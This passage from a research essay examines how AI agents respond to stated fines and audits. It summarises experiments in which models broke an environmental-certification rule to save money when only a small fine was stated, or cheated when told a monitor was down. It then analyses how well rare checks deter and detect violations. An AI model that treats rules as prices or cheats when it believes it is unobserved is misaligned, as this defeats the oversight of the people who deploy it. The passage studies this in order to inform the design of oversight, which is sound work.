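A model may also doubt what it reads about monitoring. *Propensities Please* (2026) shows that fine-tuning models on invented documents made them less likely to doubt such statements and more likely to cheat when told that the monitor was down.

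*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) is the closest test of a stated sanction risk. Twelve models acted as a company's purchasing assistant. The cheapest supplier with the legally required environmental certificate charged $5,200, and the cheapest without it charged $2,800, so a violation saved $2,400. Some prompts mentioned no fine. Others described an "unlikely" audit with a fine of $2,400, a "possible" one with $4,800, or a "likely" one with $7,200.

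Mentioning the small, unlikely fine often lowered compliance. Under a firmly worded rule, Gemini 3 Flash complied every time when the prompt mentioned no fine, 34% of the time when it mentioned the small one, and every time when it mentioned the large, likely one. When the prompt only reported that a regulation existed, the small fine lowered compliance in half of the models, for example from 93% to 40% in Kimi K2.5 and from 60% to 8% in Grok 4.1 Fast. These percentages are rough because each is based on at most 25 answers. The fine had no effect on other models, such as GPT-OSS-120B under the firm wording.

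Overweighting a small stated risk should have led to more care, but this fine cannot test for that because it equals the saving. Even certain detection would only have cancelled the gain, so no weighting of the audit probability could make the certified supplier cheaper. The medium fine breaks even at a detection probability of 50% and the large one at 33%, but "possible" and "likely" are too vague to show whether a model should assume a probability above or below those figures. The experiment does show that announcing a weak penalty can lead a model to treat a rule as a price. Okamoto and colleagues compare it with a study of day-care centres in which a fine for late pickups led parents to arrive late more often.

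The experiment also gave some models another agent's outcome to learn from. News that a peer had been fined raised compliance under the small fine from 8% to 92% in Grok 4.1 Fast and from 12% to 80% in Gemini 3 Flash. News that a peer had escaped an audit lowered compliance, but the drop was statistically significant in only two of the twelve models. A sensible learner would also react more to a fine than to an escape, because a fine is more surprising when audits are unlikely. For someone who starts with an estimate of 5% and gives it as much weight as 20 observed violations, one fine raises the estimate to 9.5% and one escape lowers it to 4.8%. Grok's 84-point rise in compliance after one report goes well beyond that, and resembles the strong reaction to the latest outcome in the gambles of Horowitz and Plonsky.

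### What rare checks can do

If models choose as GPT-4o mini did, rare checks will deter them poorly. With a 5% chance of detection, they would still commit violations in the great majority of rounds, and heavier penalties would not help. An overseer with a fixed budget would deter more violations with frequent small penalties than with rare large ones, as is true for people who rely on a few remembered outcomes.

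Deterrence is only one use of a check, however. A check also reveals violations, and neglecting the risk makes an agent easier to catch. An agent that keeps violating at a detection probability of 5% is caught at least once in 20 attempts with probability

1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64

and in 60 attempts with probability 0.95. What follows can differ from a parking fine. A driver who pays goes on deciding for himself whether to pay next time, but a company can withdraw or retrain a model after one discovery. It can also do so for every copy at once. If 100 copies each commit one violation, at least one is caught with a probability above 99%. A failure of deterrence may then last only until the first detection, if the overseer acts on it.

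These figures assume that every violation has the same independent chance of detection. This assumption is wrong when some violations carry no risk, as with slight speeding past the cameras in Říčany. A check that cannot detect a certain kind of violation will miss it every time, and an average detection rate of 5% across all kinds would hide this.

The human findings may not carry over to language models at all, because an agent that computes expected payoffs would not underweight a rare penalty. It would treat a 5% chance of losing 30 exactly like a 50% chance of losing 3. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) starts with an AI system of this kind, which weighs the gain from misbehaving against the chance of review and the penalty, although it goes on to set the rewards of the auditor and the audited system together. The commercial reasoning models that Ge and colleagues tested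 come close to behaving this way, as does the purchasing assistant that complied when the fine was large and likely but not when it was small and unlikely.

The objection weakens the case for underweighting in the most capable models more than it weakens the case against rare checks. An agent that computes payoffs still needs a value for p. If its context holds only the current task, it starts each session with no record of past penalties, and at a 5% penalty rate most short sessions contain none. How soon it should discount the risk depends on its starting estimate, as it does for a person with a clean record. In such a model, the gap between true and assumed risk would come from sampling error, and telling the model the true rate would close it, if the model believed what it was told.

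An agent that only calculates payoffs would also break a rule whenever the expected penalty is smaller than the gain. People may obey a poorly enforced rule because they overweight rare penalties or because they respect the rule, but such an agent has neither reason. It also isn't clear what would serve as the fine for a language model. Points mattered in the gambles because the prompt told the model to collect them, and a deployed model has no money to lose. Sonnet 5.5 cheated less after sentences that threatened no penalty, so its response to oversight cannot have come from multiplying a probability by a stated penalty.

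For an overseer, the harm done before the first detection may matter more than which of these descriptions fits. At a 5% detection rate, an agent that violates steadily gets away with 19 violations on average before a check catches one. Someone can correct all 19 afterwards if they are padded expense reports, but if they are deleted databases or unrecoverable payments, the overseer needs to check every deletion or payment before it takes effect.
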